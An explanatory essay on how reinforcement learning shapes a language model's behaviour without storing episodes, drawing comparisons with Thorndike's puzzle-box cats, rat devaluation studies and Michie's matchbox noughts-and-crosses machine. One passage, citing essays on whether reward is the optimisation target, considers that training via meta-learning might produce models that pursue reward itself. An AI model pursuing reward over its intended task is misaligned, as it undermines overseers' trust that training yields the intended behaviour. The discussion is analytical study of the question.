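# How reinforcement learning changes behaviour without storing episodes

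## Policies, rewards and what counts as a record

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program by scoring what it does. Suppose a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, gets the question "What is 17 times 24?" and answers 398. A checking program compares this with the correct answer, 408, and marks it wrong. Training software then very slightly changes some numbers inside the model so that 398 becomes a less likely reply. After many rounds over many questions, the model gives 408 far more often than it used to, but it contains no record of the attempt that produced 398, the mark or the date.

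Most people would say that a pupil with the same history tried something, saw that it failed and learned from it. How much of that description fits the program depends on a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning changes a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Van Roy (2025) shows in the lecture notes *Policy Gradient Methods* how a language model fits this definition. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws one of them. Adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, determine those probabilities, and a big model has billions of them. Changing the policy's behaviour requires changing either its input or its parameters.

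An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. For a language model, it is usually one complete response, also called a rollout or a completion. The reward is the number that the training procedure assigns to the episode, or to an action within it, and the update is the resulting change in the parameters. Policy-gradient methods are the family of algorithms that made reinforcement learning popular for language models. In these methods, the training software samples episodes, scores them, adjusts the parameters and discards the episodes, often repeating this cycle thousands of times.

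The policy samples by drawing its actions for a task at random according to its current probabilities, so the same problem can yield 398 on one attempt and 408 on the next. Without this variety the method would stall, because the scorer would have no different answers to compare.

Then a checking program, a person or a second model scores the result. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) distinguishes this score, or reward, from the error signal in ordinary supervised training, which measures how far the software's output was from a known right output. A reward only evaluates the output. Barto compares it to the rating of a film critic who hands out fresh or rotten tomatoes with no concrete idea of how the film could have been better. The critic need not even have seen the film, and could rely on other viewers' reactions. Similarly, a cross beside 398 marks the answer as wrong without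 giving the correct answer, 408.

To adjust the policy, the software calculates which small change in the parameters would make the sampled actions more probable. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it moves the parameters in that direction if the outcome was good and in the opposite direction if it was bad. It then discards the episodes and starts again with the updated policy, because the calculation assumes that the episodes came from the current policy, and the old ones came from the policy before the update.

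*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) describes this loop in a commercial product. Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores zero, so showing a suggestion raises the expected score only if the chance of acceptance is above one in four. The company put each version of the model in front of users, collected their reactions and adjusted the parameters. It then had to collect new reactions, because the old ones concerned the previous version. Each cycle took an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. These are the company's own figures,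 and they compare two whole models, so they do not isolate the effect of any one detail of the training, but both changes are in the direction the scoring would be expected to produce.

### Four places where an outcome might stay

Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company has extensive data on which suggestions users accepted. The model works from the state of the user's code, not from those data. Whether a system "remembers" an outcome depends on where the outcome is kept and what can access it. It could be in the trainer's own storage, a memory that the agent can consult, the current episode, or the parameters.

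The trainer's storage includes logs, which engineers may keep for years, and temporary batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. A rollout buffer fills with new episodes, up to about 65,000 tokens in an example with a 70-billion-parameter model. The software typically makes three to ten passes over them, then empties the buffer. Other kinds of reinforcement learning use a replay buffer, which stores millions of past steps for repeated use.

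GRPO, a common algorithm for training models to reason, is if anything more wasteful of episodes than PPO. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, point out that it normally uses each episode for one update and then discards it. They tried keeping episodes for up to ten training steps and favouring those that stood out from their group, such as a lone correct answer among failures, for reuse. Average scores on five maths benchmarks rose by about 0.6 percentage points for their two smaller models and 1.66 for the largest, although the largest model's gain is no bigger than the variation between training runs. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, claims that replay buffers perform poorly for language models. Yoo and colleagues' result suggests that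 replay can help a little if the stored episodes are recent enough.

Either way, the buffer is part of the training software. The software runs the stored episodes back through the model to compute an update, but the policy does not receive the buffer as input on its next task.

By contrast, a file that an agent can consult is a record in the full everyday sense, and keeping one requires no change in the agent's parameters. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, gives Claude models a directory of files that persist between sessions, and the model can create, edit and read them as it works. If it notes in a file that a command failed, it can look that up the next day.

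The current episode can also hold an outcome, for as long as it lasts. If the model writes 398, multiplies again, gets 408 and corrects itself, it can use the failed attempt because it is still in the text. The model can also use the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes that text. Training can encourage such self-correction. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes maths experiments in which the models came to backtrack, check their own work and write longer reasoning. When the episode ends, the model can no longer use the text or the activations unless someone feeds them back in, as designers sometimes do. Jain cites a 2022 finding about GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, which had a small filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. One of the filter's eleven inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

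That leaves the parameters as a possible record. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* uses the term "parametric memory" for the knowledge in a model's weights, such as facts that it can recite without a document. Models acquire these facts as a side effect of being trained to predict text. Since parameters can hold such specific information, they might also hold a trace of a particular episode. Finding out whether reinforcement learning leaves such traces requires experiments.

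The training loop is designed to shift the probabilities of actions. Barto describes the memory involved in trial-and-error learning as a set of associations between situations and the actions that have so far worked best in them. Thorndike described animal learning in much the same terms in his law of effect, the principle that satisfying results strengthen the link between a situation and a response.

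### Effects and records

An episodic record is stored information from which someone could recover a particular attempt and its outcome. An effect is any difference that the attempt made. An attempt can have an effect without leaving an episodic record. Similarly, every payment changes a bank balance, but nobody can recover a single payment from the balance alone, because many different histories would produce the same figure.

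A policy that learns "without stored records" cannot look up an episode. The episode still has an effect, since otherwise there would be no learning. The training loop alone does not establish the stronger claim that an investigator with full access to the parameters could find no trace of the episode.

An attempt can also be recorded without affecting the model's parameters. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If all of them are right, or all wrong, the comparison provides no training signal, and Yoo and colleagues' procedure drops the whole group. The trainer's logs may still contain the full text of those attempts.

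A policy lacks records of its training results because the training procedure has no step that writes them down as a list, not because the policy has no room for them. *LoRA Without Regret* describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained a model on maths problems while adjusting only a small add-on to its parameters. There were about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt contributes one bit of information, right or wrong, the run supplies 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number, so every result would have fitted. It learned as well as a model whose parameters could all change.

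The figure of one bit is rough, and Thinking Machines offers it as an assumption. An update depends on the tokens the policy sampled as well as the reward they received, so an episode can change the parameters in ways that a count of rewards leaves out. Even so, it is odd that so little information changes behaviour so much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that a model can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred to a few thousand steps, using one number per attempt, where an attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

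The essay's explanation is that earlier training on text has already supplied almost everything the task needs, so the reward only has to move the parameters a short distance in a very precise direction. In a large model, a small change in parameters can change behaviour a lot. This is conjecture, though the success of the tiny add-on is consistent with it. If it is right, the model in the opening example could already produce 408 some of the time, and training changed how often it did.

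### What a reward changes, and what the model has learned

Whenever behaviour changes this way, we can ask what exactly a reward changes and whether "it learned that this works" correctly describes the result.

Many of the algorithms that Lambert describes assign the same score to every token of a response. If the model reaches the right answer through a muddled step, the update strengthens that step along with the others, and only updates from many other episodes can separate the useful steps from the rest. *Reward is not the optimization target* proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Its example is a machine whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The button press strengthens whatever internal routines led to that moment, perhaps one that grabs any trash-like object near the centre of view. This can happen without the machine having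 the button press as its goal.

*Models Don’t “Get Reward”* makes the same point by describing training from the model's perspective. The model starts each episode with no memories, acts, and stops. Between episodes someone alters it slightly, but the reward never reaches it. The essay concludes that training is more like breeding from the dogs that sit than giving a dog biscuits for sitting.

That comparison probably goes too far. Barto agrees that reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in generating alternatives and favouring the ones that work. But he distinguishes it from methods that evolve a population of candidates, which typically do not link situations to actions as reinforcement learning does. The loop described above repeatedly adjusts one policy, without eliminating any candidates. Also, the reward is kept out of the model's input only by convention. As a comment beneath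 the essay points out, a designer could include it.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* raises a more serious objection, arguing that the thesis fails even for ordinary policy-gradient training because of meta-learning, in which training produces a model that runs its own learning process. Such a model might well come to pursue reward. The argument from the mechanics of the training loop therefore shows that a policy need not have reward as its goal, but leaves open whether some policies do.

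A successful run of the training loop gives a model a disposition, so the model has learned *to* do something. To have learned *that* something works, it must have some representation of the connection between the act and its result. Cursor's Tab model behaves as though it had learned that programmers reject speculative suggestions. Jain writes that the model "presumably" contains an estimate of the chance of acceptance, or at least of whether that chance exceeds 25 per cent, and leaves the matter to the optimiser.

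The model may have learned to estimate whether a suggestion will be accepted, but the acceptance figures would look the same if it had only learned surface features of code that tend to go with rejection. The two kinds of model could make identical suggestions on familiar code, and would differ only on code where those features no longer go with rejection.

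## Thorndike's cats and the law of effect

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike faced a similar problem with cats. A cat that opens a gate may understand the latch, or it may once have hit the latch by accident and got into the habit of hitting it. Someone who sees only the finished performance can't tell which. The naturalist George Romanes had described his coachman's cat, which used to jump at a stable door, press the thumb-piece of the latch with one paw and push off the doorpost with its hind legs. Romanes concluded that the cat had watched people use the door and reasoned that a paw could do what a hand did.

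Thorndike distrusted stories like this, partly because people didn't report the thousands of cats that failed to open a door. He wanted to watch the skill develop from the first attempt, and he published his results in June 1898. Clark (2019), in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*, points out that Thorndike was only 23 when he did the work and had studied psychology for just two years, and that the experiments included more controls than their reputation for simplicity suggests.

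### The boxes

Most of the boxes were about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with bars on the front. A weight pulled the door open as soon as the cat released the bolt. In box A the cat had to pull a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor, and in box C it had to turn a wooden button. Box G had an ordinary thumb latch, and the cat had to push the door as well as press the latch. Box K required three separate acts. Thorndike put a very hungry cat inside, left food in sight outside, and timed how long the cat took to escape. If the cat was still inside after ten or fifteen minutes, he usually took it out without feeding it. Then he repeated the trial, often dozens of times.

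The younger cats squeezed into gaps, bit the bars and clawed at whatever they could reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without stopping, and paid little attention to the food. Eventually a paw would catch the loop. Cat 12 took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds to escape box A in its first six trials. By the end of 24 trials it was getting out in six or seven seconds. Plotted by trial, its times drop and then flatten, with many reversals on the way down.

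Every cat that Thorndike tried in boxes A and C learned to escape, but five of the eight that he tried with the thumb latch never mastered it. Box Z had no mechanism, and Thorndike opened it when the cat licked itself. The cats could not have worked out why licking should open a door, but they came to lick themselves as soon as he put them in. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue, and Thorndike admitted that he didn't know why.

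### Reasoning and recall

Thorndike argued against reasoning mainly from the shape of the escape-time curves. If a cat had seen how a complicated mechanism worked, its escape time should have dropped suddenly to a few seconds and stayed there. He allowed that a cat might learn a very simple act in one trial without reasoning, so only a sudden drop on a hard task would count, and he found none that he thought required reasoning to explain. Cat 1's record with the thumb latch was especially hard for Romanes to explain, because a cat that understood the latch should have remained able to open it. The cat escaped six times, once in 50 seconds, and then failed four trials in a row, the last lasting an hour.

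The cats did not learn from being put through the movement, either. Thorndike took cat 2's paw and worked the thumb latch with it 141 times, releasing and feeding the cat each time. The cat still failed to open the door when left to itself for a total of nearly two hours. Thorndike concluded that success strengthens a movement only if the animal makes the movement itself.

Thorndike's evidence about memory came from a different task, in which he taught cat 10 to climb some wire netting when he said "I must feed those cats" and to stay down when he said "I will not feed them". The cat took 380 trials with the second sentence to stop climbing in response to it. After eighty days without practice, it was making mistakes again, and these gradually became less frequent over 50 trials. Thorndike argued that if the cat had at any moment remembered that this sentence meant no fish, the mistakes would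 have stopped at once. He compared an animal like this cat to a swimmer who jumps off a pier at the start of summer and swims without thinking back to last year.

These arguments are weaker than the records they rest on. Thorndike treated memory as all or nothing, but people often half-remember things, and a cat with patchy recall might also have improved unevenly. Some of the boxes also hid part of the mechanism. In one version the string ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, so the cat couldn't have learned by looking how the loop moved the bolt. The curves are good evidence that cats can master these tasks without insight or recall, but much weaker evidence that cats lack either one.

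Thorndike accepted that cats might have some ideas. In another experiment he clapped, said that he must feed the cats, and brought fish ten seconds later. After thirty to sixty trials, the first cats he tested were climbing the netting before he moved. He thought they were probably picturing what came next, though he conceded that the signal might have become directly linked to climbing.

### The law and its parts

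According to Hearst's *After the Puzzle Boxes* (1999), the name "law of effect" seems to have first appeared in print in 1905. In the 1911 version of the law, responses closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", and so more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection and makes the response less likely. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the bigger the change.

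The law of effect needs varied behaviour to select from. In Thorndike's boxes, the variation came from instinct and from habits the cat had formed in earlier boxes, so it was far from random. Barto likewise allows a machine's alternatives to come from a sophisticated process, provided the learner doesn't fully know the outcome of a trial beforehand.

Consequences then select among the things the animal has done, and this selection changes a bond between a situation and a response. Thorndike noted that cats did not go around clawing all day after clawing had worked in a box. The clawing was tied to the box, and this tie distinguishes learning from mere search. Barto explains that once good responses are tied to their situations, searching gets easier and may eventually become unnecessary.

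Hearst warns that students often misunderstand what the bond contains. For Thorndike, the bond linked the inside of the box to the movement, and satisfaction strengthened that link without being part of it. The cat came to feel like clawing but did not come to expect fish. On this reading, the law is very close to the training loop for a language model, where the reward is normally kept out of the model's input.

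Critics asked how satisfaction could strengthen a response that was already over. Thorndike suggested that some physiological trace of the connection lasts until the reward arrives. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, regarded all such physiology as speculation and observed that an experimenter can detect the effect only on the next occasion. Training software avoids the difficulty by keeping the episode until it has a score.

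### Giving up the weakening half

Around 1930 Thorndike returned to experiments on learning and decided that he had been wrong about two things. One was a companion principle, the law of exercise, which held that repetition alone strengthens a response. He asked blindfolded people to draw hundreds of four-inch lines and did not tell them how they were doing. The lengths they drew most often at first did not come to dominate, although they should have under the law of exercise. When he told them how long their lines were, they improved.

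The other was punishment. In a typical experiment, a chick chose between three alleys. One led to a minute of what Thorndike called "freedom, food, and company", and the other two led to 30 seconds shut in a small space. Reward reliably strengthened a choice, while confinement did little or nothing to weaken one. Thorndike found the same pattern in people. They answered each word in a long list with a number or another word, and the experimenter called each answer "right" or "wrong". People tended to repeat the answers called "right", but did not seem to give up the ones called "wrong".

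Thorndike therefore dropped the second half of his law. He now thought that punishment, if it works at all, works indirectly, by making the animal vary its behaviour until it does something that is rewarded. He even held that a punished response is strengthened more by occurring than it is weakened by the punishment, which, as Postman notes, reintroduces the law of exercise.

How well this holds up depends on the baseline. For a question with five possible answers, Thorndike assumed a person would repeat any given answer 20 per cent of the time by chance. But people favour some answers over others. Suppose someone gives a favourite answer 40 per cent of the time, and hearing "wrong" reduces this to 30 per cent. The punishment has made the answer less likely, but compared with the 20 per cent baseline, it seems to have strengthened it.

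Postman reports that experimenters who measured the baseline, instead of assuming it, found that "wrong" weakened answers about as much as "right" strengthened them. Thorndike's group still found no weakening when they allowed for people's favourite answers, so the baseline may not fully explain the different results.

There were other reasons to doubt the results. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the chick trials, recalled that chicks often refused to enter any alley just after a punishment, and that the results left out these refusals. Hearst also questions whether half a minute of confinement is a fair match for a minute of food and company. With five possible answers, "right" identifies the answer, while "wrong" still leaves four candidates. When one experimenter equalised the numbers of right and wrong alternatives, "wrong" clearly weakened the responses it followed. The same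 imbalance matters for a language model trained only on its mistakes.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who at first agreed with Thorndike, later accepted that punishment could be quite effective if it was severe enough. The asymmetry Thorndike found between reward and punishment probably came largely from the mild punishments and lopsided tasks he used.

Thorndike was proudest of what he called the spread of effect, his finding that people also repeated "wrong" answers more often when these were close to a "right" one in the list. Later experiments support this only for the answers just after the right one. Even so, it suggests that a reward can strengthen responses that did not produce it, as happens in superstitious behaviour.

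### What makes an outcome satisfying

The word "wrong" may not have punished anybody. The right answers were arbitrary, so a mistake didn't reflect on a person's intelligence, and Postman suggests that people may have taken the word as a signal to try another guess. Thorndike had assumed that "right" was satisfying and "wrong" annoying, without checking either assumption separately from the words' effects on learning.

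This is a case of a more general objection, that the law of effect can't be tested. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid, and often acts to reach or keep. Critics replied that this reduces the law to the statement that animals do what they do. If a reinforcer is just whatever strengthens a response, then whenever a response failed to get stronger, Thorndike could say that the outcome had not been satisfying. His later account made this problem worse by attributing the strengthening to an "O.K. reaction", an unknown process in the neurons with no measurable properties, which an experimenter could infer only after the learning had happened.

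According to Postman, the law is useful only if satisfaction has an independent definition. Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist, met this condition by tying reinforcement to the reduction of biological needs such as hunger, since an experimenter can establish that a rat is hungry before training starts. But animals also learn when no need is immediately reduced, so Hull had to add that other stimuli acquire reinforcing power by association with things such as food. As he extended this idea, his theory ruled out less.

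A more modest reply, which psychologists usually credit to Paul Meehl, is to identify a reinforcer in one task and use it to predict learning in another. If fish strengthens loop-pulling in box A, it should also strengthen button-turning in box C. That prediction could fail, so the law has some content, although it doesn't explain why fish works as a reinforcer. The prediction probably won't hold for every outcome and response, so the law is best read as a claim about outcomes that have passed such a test.

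The objection hardly arises in reinforcement learning on a computer, because before training begins the designers specify both the reward and how it changes the parameters.

### Learning a maze without food

If "right" can be a signal as well as a satisfier, animals may also learn facts from outcomes. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought they did, and he and his colleagues argued that even electric shocks could work by giving the animal information.

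The classic evidence comes from a 1930 experiment in which Tolman and Honzik ran hungry rats repeatedly through a maze with many blind alleys and counted their wrong turns. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found none at first but later found it on every run. According to the law of effect, the third group should have begun to improve when the food appeared, about as gradually as the first group had. Instead, their errors fell abruptly, and they were soon doing at least as well as the first group.

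Psychologists call this latent learning. The rats had evidently learned much about the maze while there was no food to stamp anything in, and the food gave them a reason to use what they knew. A defender of the law could answer that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward, which had been strengthening the correct turns all along. But then most of the improvement should have appeared before the food did. Thorndike's theory defines learning as becoming more likely to respond in a certain way, so it can't account for knowledge that an animal isn't yet using.

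### Spoiling the reward

Outcome devaluation is a more precise test because it changes the value of a reward after training is over. Adams and Dickinson published the best-known early version in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food and others ill after they ate the free food, with no lever present, so that each group came to dislike one of the two. When the lever was returned, pressing it produced no food. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed the lever less than the others.

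Thorndike's version of the law of effect can't explain this. Pressing had never been followed by illness or by food the rat disliked, so nothing could have weakened the bond between lever and pressing. If that bond was all the rats had, both groups should have pressed equally. The difference means that the rats had connected pressing with a particular food, and that how much they now liked the food affected whether they pressed. General sickness doesn't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill. It also matters that the lever gave no food, because otherwise the rats could have learned that pressing now led to food they disliked.

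Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on the outcome the animal expects and on how much it currently wants that outcome. They call it a habit if the animal keeps responding even though the reward has lost its value. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) describes how training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Early in training, a rat usually stops pressing for food that has become repulsive, but after extensive training it keeps pressing.

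Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the overtrained rat relies on a stored value for pressing, built up by past rewards. Making the food repulsive somewhere else doesn't change this value, and only further presses with bad results would lower it. A rival explanation is that repetition alone strengthens the response, whatever the size of the rewards. This is close to the law of exercise, which Thorndike had given up. On both accounts, the rat doesn't consult the food's present value when it presses. This makes the response faster and means it requires less attention, but it also makes the response less flexible. Similarly, a driver who changes jobs may absent-mindedly take the old route to work.

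Failing the test does not prove that a response is a habit. Wang and Monterosso point out that a person might repeat last week's choice because thinking it through again isn't worth the effort. That person is also insensitive to the current outcome, but is relying on a memory of an earlier decision. Habits don't require such a memory, since people with amnesia can form them normally. Everyday habits also sometimes respond to outcomes. For example, smokers who receive small daily payments for not smoking are more likely to abstain.

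Still, devaluation experiments can test whether an animal has learned that an action works or has only learned to perform it. A lightly trained rat has learned that the lever brings a certain food, while an overtrained rat behaves as if it had only learned to press. Thorndike's law describes the overtrained rat reasonably well, but it leaves out the expectation that guides the lightly trained rat's pressing.

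### What counts as trial and error

A learning rule carries out trial-and-error learning in Thorndike's sense if it does the following:

- It lets the learner produce different responses to the same situation, without fully knowing beforehand how they will turn out.
- It uses an evaluation of what the learner did, which need not identify the correct response.
- It makes responses with good results more likely. The 1911 law also requires it to make responses with bad results less likely, but Thorndike's later version does not.
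- It ties the change to the situation, so that a cat claws more in the box and not everywhere else.
- It carries the change over to later trials, so that the learner needs less searching each time.

The rule doesn't have to store the outcome, give the learner an expectation of it, or keep any memory of the trial.

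## A matchbox machine that learned noughts and crosses

In 1961 Donald Michie described a machine, made of little more than matchboxes and coloured beads, that meets all of these conditions. Thorndike could only infer what had changed inside a cat, but anyone can see what has changed in this machine by opening the matchboxes and counting the beads.

Michie had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and by 1960 he was a senior lecturer in surgical science at the University of Edinburgh. According to Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, being in surgical science did little to help him get time on a computer, so Michie built his learning machine by hand. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. In noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three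 in a row wins. If neither makes a mistake, the game is a draw.

### Boxes and beads

MENACE always plays first, as noughts, and has a matchbox for each position it can face. Brooks counts 2,201 such positions over the machine's first four turns, but many are rotations or mirror images of each other. Treating these as the same position leaves 304: one for the first turn, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth. The fifth turn needs no box, because only one square is empty. Michie counted 287 in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), but the later copies that Brooks found all have 304.

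Each bead colour in a box stands for a square the machine could take. Michie started with four beads of each colour in the first-turn box, three in the second-turn boxes, two in the third and one in the fourth. He left out duplicate moves as well as duplicate positions. On an empty board all the corners are equivalent, as are the middles of the four sides, so the first box needs only white beads for a corner, lilac for the middle of a side and gold for the centre.

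To make a move, an operator finds the box for the current position, then shakes and tilts it so that the beads run down into a V-shaped partition. The first bead to reach the point of the V decides the move. After the game, the operator adjusts every box the machine used. For a win, each box gets three extra beads of the colour it produced, and for a draw it gets one. For a loss, the operator removes the bead that decided the move from each box.

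The bead counts are the machine's parameters, and the proportions of colours in the boxes are its policy.

### A lost game

Oliver Child, a school student who built a copy, works through a short game that the machine loses in Chalkdust's *Menace*. The version below uses Michie's colours and starting numbers.

The operator opens the box for the empty board and draws a lilac bead, so the machine puts a nought in the top middle square. The opponent takes the centre. The box for this position has beads for four distinct moves, and the operator draws a white one, for the top left corner. The machine now has two noughts in the top row. The opponent blocks the third square, which also gives them two crosses on a diagonal, so the machine needs to take the bottom left corner. The third box has beads for all five empty squares, and the operator draws a black one, for the middle left. The opponent takes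 the bottom left corner and wins.

| Machine's turn | Square taken | Beads for that move before the loss | Beads after it | Change in the move's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Top middle | 4 of 12 | 3 of 11 | 33% to 27% |
| Second | Top left | 3 of 12 | 2 of 11 | 25% to 18% |
| Third | Middle left | 2 of 10 | 1 of 9 | 20% to 11% |

Only the machine's third move was a mistake. It could still have drawn by blocking the diagonal, so its first two moves had done no harm. The operator still takes one bead from each box.

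Losing one bead changes the odds more in a box with few beads. Michie therefore started the boxes for later moves with fewer beads, since a late move is more likely to be responsible for the result. Removing one black bead from the third box raises the odds against black from 4:1 to 8:1. The chance of the correct move rises only from 20 to 22 per cent, because the loss gives no information about which move was correct.

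If the opponent had overlooked the corner, the machine could have taken it on the next turn and completed the left-hand column. The third box would then have gained three black beads, and the machine would have repeated its blunder 38 per cent of the time.

### Two days of play

Michie's paper charts the machine's first tournament, and Gardner's *How to build a game-learning machine* (1962) describes it in words. Michie played 220 games over two days. He won easily at first, but within twenty games the machine was opening only in the corner and drawing consistently. It stopped using the other two openings after losing all eight of their beads, which takes at least eight defeats. Michie then tried unsound moves to try to trap the machine. These worked until the machine learned to counter them, and he withdrew after losing eight games out of ten.

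A perfect player never loses at noughts and crosses, so MENACE's wins depended on Michie's unsound moves. Gardner's conclusion that it had become a master player was therefore too generous.

Brooks could not reproduce such strong results in simulation, and found that the machine's skill depended heavily on its training opponent. After 4,000 games against a perfect player, MENACE always drew with that player. But it won only 38 per cent of its games against an opponent who moved at random a quarter of the time, probably because it had never won in training and so had no winning moves to strengthen. Training against this error-prone opponent raised the figure to 56 per cent. Training against a completely random opponent hardly helped MENACE against the perfect player, who won 72 per cent of their games, compared with 76 per cent before any training.

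Brooks suspects that Michie chose his early games to teach the machine and later played rather randomly. Michie noted that learning against random play takes far longer, because an expert's games cover only a small part of the possible positions. Still, the tournament shows that a few hundred small changes in bead counts can turn random play into competent play against a particular opponent.

### What the drawers hold

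During a game, MENACE has an episodic record that serves the same purpose as a rollout buffer. The operator leaves each used drawer open and, in Brooks's account, puts the drawn bead on the table in front of it. Together, the beads and the pictures on the open boxes show both players' moves up to the machine's last turn. This record is gone once the operator has adjusted the beads and shut the drawers. Michie's chart preserved the results, as a trainer's log does, but the operator never consults it to choose a move.

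The closed boxes cannot replace either, because different histories can produce the same counts. For example, the third box ends up with four black beads whether the lost game above comes before or after the imagined win, in which the machine made the same first three moves and then took the corner. The number of black beads goes from two to five to four if the win comes first, and from two to one to four if the loss does.

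The order of the games makes no difference to the rest of the machine either. The first box ends with six lilac beads, the second with five white beads, and the fourth, which only the won game uses, with four beads for the winning corner. Examining every matchbox would therefore not reveal which of the two histories had occurred.

They could still make an informed guess from how the machine works. A win makes it more likely to repeat its moves, and a loss makes it less likely to. If the opponent's habits stay the same, the win-first history is about 13 times as probable as the other, but the guess would sometimes be wrong.

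In some boxes, an investigator who already knew a move's results could work out their order. A fourth-turn box starts with one bead per colour, so a move that loses the first time it is played is removed for good. If a move from such a box has one win and one loss, the win must have come first. The bead count alone would not be enough to show this, because two draws would also leave three beads.

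The order of results usually doesn't affect the final bead counts, because each result adds or removes a fixed number of beads. Michie later wrote a computer version that compared each result with a weighted average of earlier ones, now called a baseline. A draw then counted as a reward if the machine had mostly been losing, and as a punishment if it had mostly been winning. Under this rule, a win after a loss strengthens a move more than a win before one, so the order does affect the final state. But many different runs of results could produce the same average, and in practice the program only approximated it, using blocks of a hundred games.

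### What the counts preserve

For any move in MENACE, the change in the number of beads since the start equals three times the move's wins, plus its draws, minus its losses. If the count is above its starting value, the machine has won or drawn with the move at least once. If no beads are left, it has lost with the move at least as many times as there were beads at the start. If the count equals its starting value, the machine may never have tried the move, or it may have drawn once and lost once with it, or won once and lost three times.

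The bead counts also show how firmly a preference is established, which the probabilities leave out. A move with 4 beads out of 12 is as likely as one with 400 out of 1,200, but a single loss cuts the first from 33 to 27 per cent and barely affects the second. Brooks's simulated machine began with 1,720 beads and sometimes had more than 35,000 after 4,000 games, with as many as 6,500 of one colour in one box. One loss would barely change how a box like that plays. Its count shows that the move has a long history of success, but not which games it succeeded in.

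MENACE has learned to play certain moves, but nothing in the boxes represents what those moves lead to. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost, a person would adapt immediately, but MENACE would keep completing rows until it had lost enough beads, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

### Luck, empty boxes and isolated lessons

MENACE rewards bad moves in games it wins, just as it punishes good moves in games it loses. Child, writing in Chalkdust, trained a computer version for hundreds of games against a random player, who often failed to block. The machine won with poor moves, strengthened them, and sometimes played irrationally against Child afterwards. Michie had a similar problem in his own simulations, where neither of two runs against a random opponent produced infallible play. He thought the rewards and punishments were so strong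 that early results changed the machine's play too much, and that their effect never entirely wore off.

Gardner designed a smaller machine with a more careful method for penalising bad moves. It has 24 boxes and plays hexapawn, a game with three pawns a side on a three-by-three board. After a loss, the operator removes only the bead for the machine's last move. That move is always a losing one, because it let the opponent win at once. If a box becomes empty, every move from that position loses, so the operator then removes the bead for the machine's previous move. In a typical run, the machine played perfectly after 36 games, 11 of them defeats. In a longer game, it would probably take many more defeats before the operator removed the bead for an early mistake.

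An empty box is also a problem for MENACE, which has to resign when it reaches one. This makes sense if the position is hopeless, but the box for the empty board can also run out. On Brooks's figures, an untrained machine loses 76 per cent of its games against a perfect player and draws the rest, so its opening box at first loses about one bead every two games. That box starts with 12 beads, so the machine has to improve fairly quickly or it will be unable to play at all. Child found that adding beads to this box prevented the problem but slowed the learning. Scroggs (2015), in *MENACE*, also uses more beads in every box of his online version.

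Even when a box still has beads, it may run out of one colour. A move gains beads only when the machine plays it, so a good move that loses too often early on is removed permanently.

The remaining limit, which more games can't fix, is that adjusting one box has no effect on any other. Brooks writes that "each matchbox is a kingdom unto itself". After the lost game above, MENACE is a little less likely to ignore the threat on that diagonal in that position, but no less likely to ignore a threat in any other position, unless it is a rotation or reflection of the same one. The lesson carries over to those versions because Michie decided that they should share a box.

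A child who knows what a row is can learn to complete their own row when possible and otherwise block the opponent's. Brooks tested a player that follows these two rules and moves at random when neither applies. It won 86 per cent of its games against a random opponent, the same share as MENACE after 4,000 games of practice. MENACE would have to learn the two rules separately in every box where they apply. A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so one update can change its behaviour in all of them.

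## One policy-gradient update worked through in numbers

A neural network has numerical parameters instead of beads, so the training software has to calculate how much to change each parameter. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gives a general rule for this calculation.

Ronald Williams called his algorithm REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is a step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility measures how each parameter affects the probability of the action the policy took. Versions of REINFORCE are still used to train language models, as Van Roy notes.

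### From expected reward to an update rule

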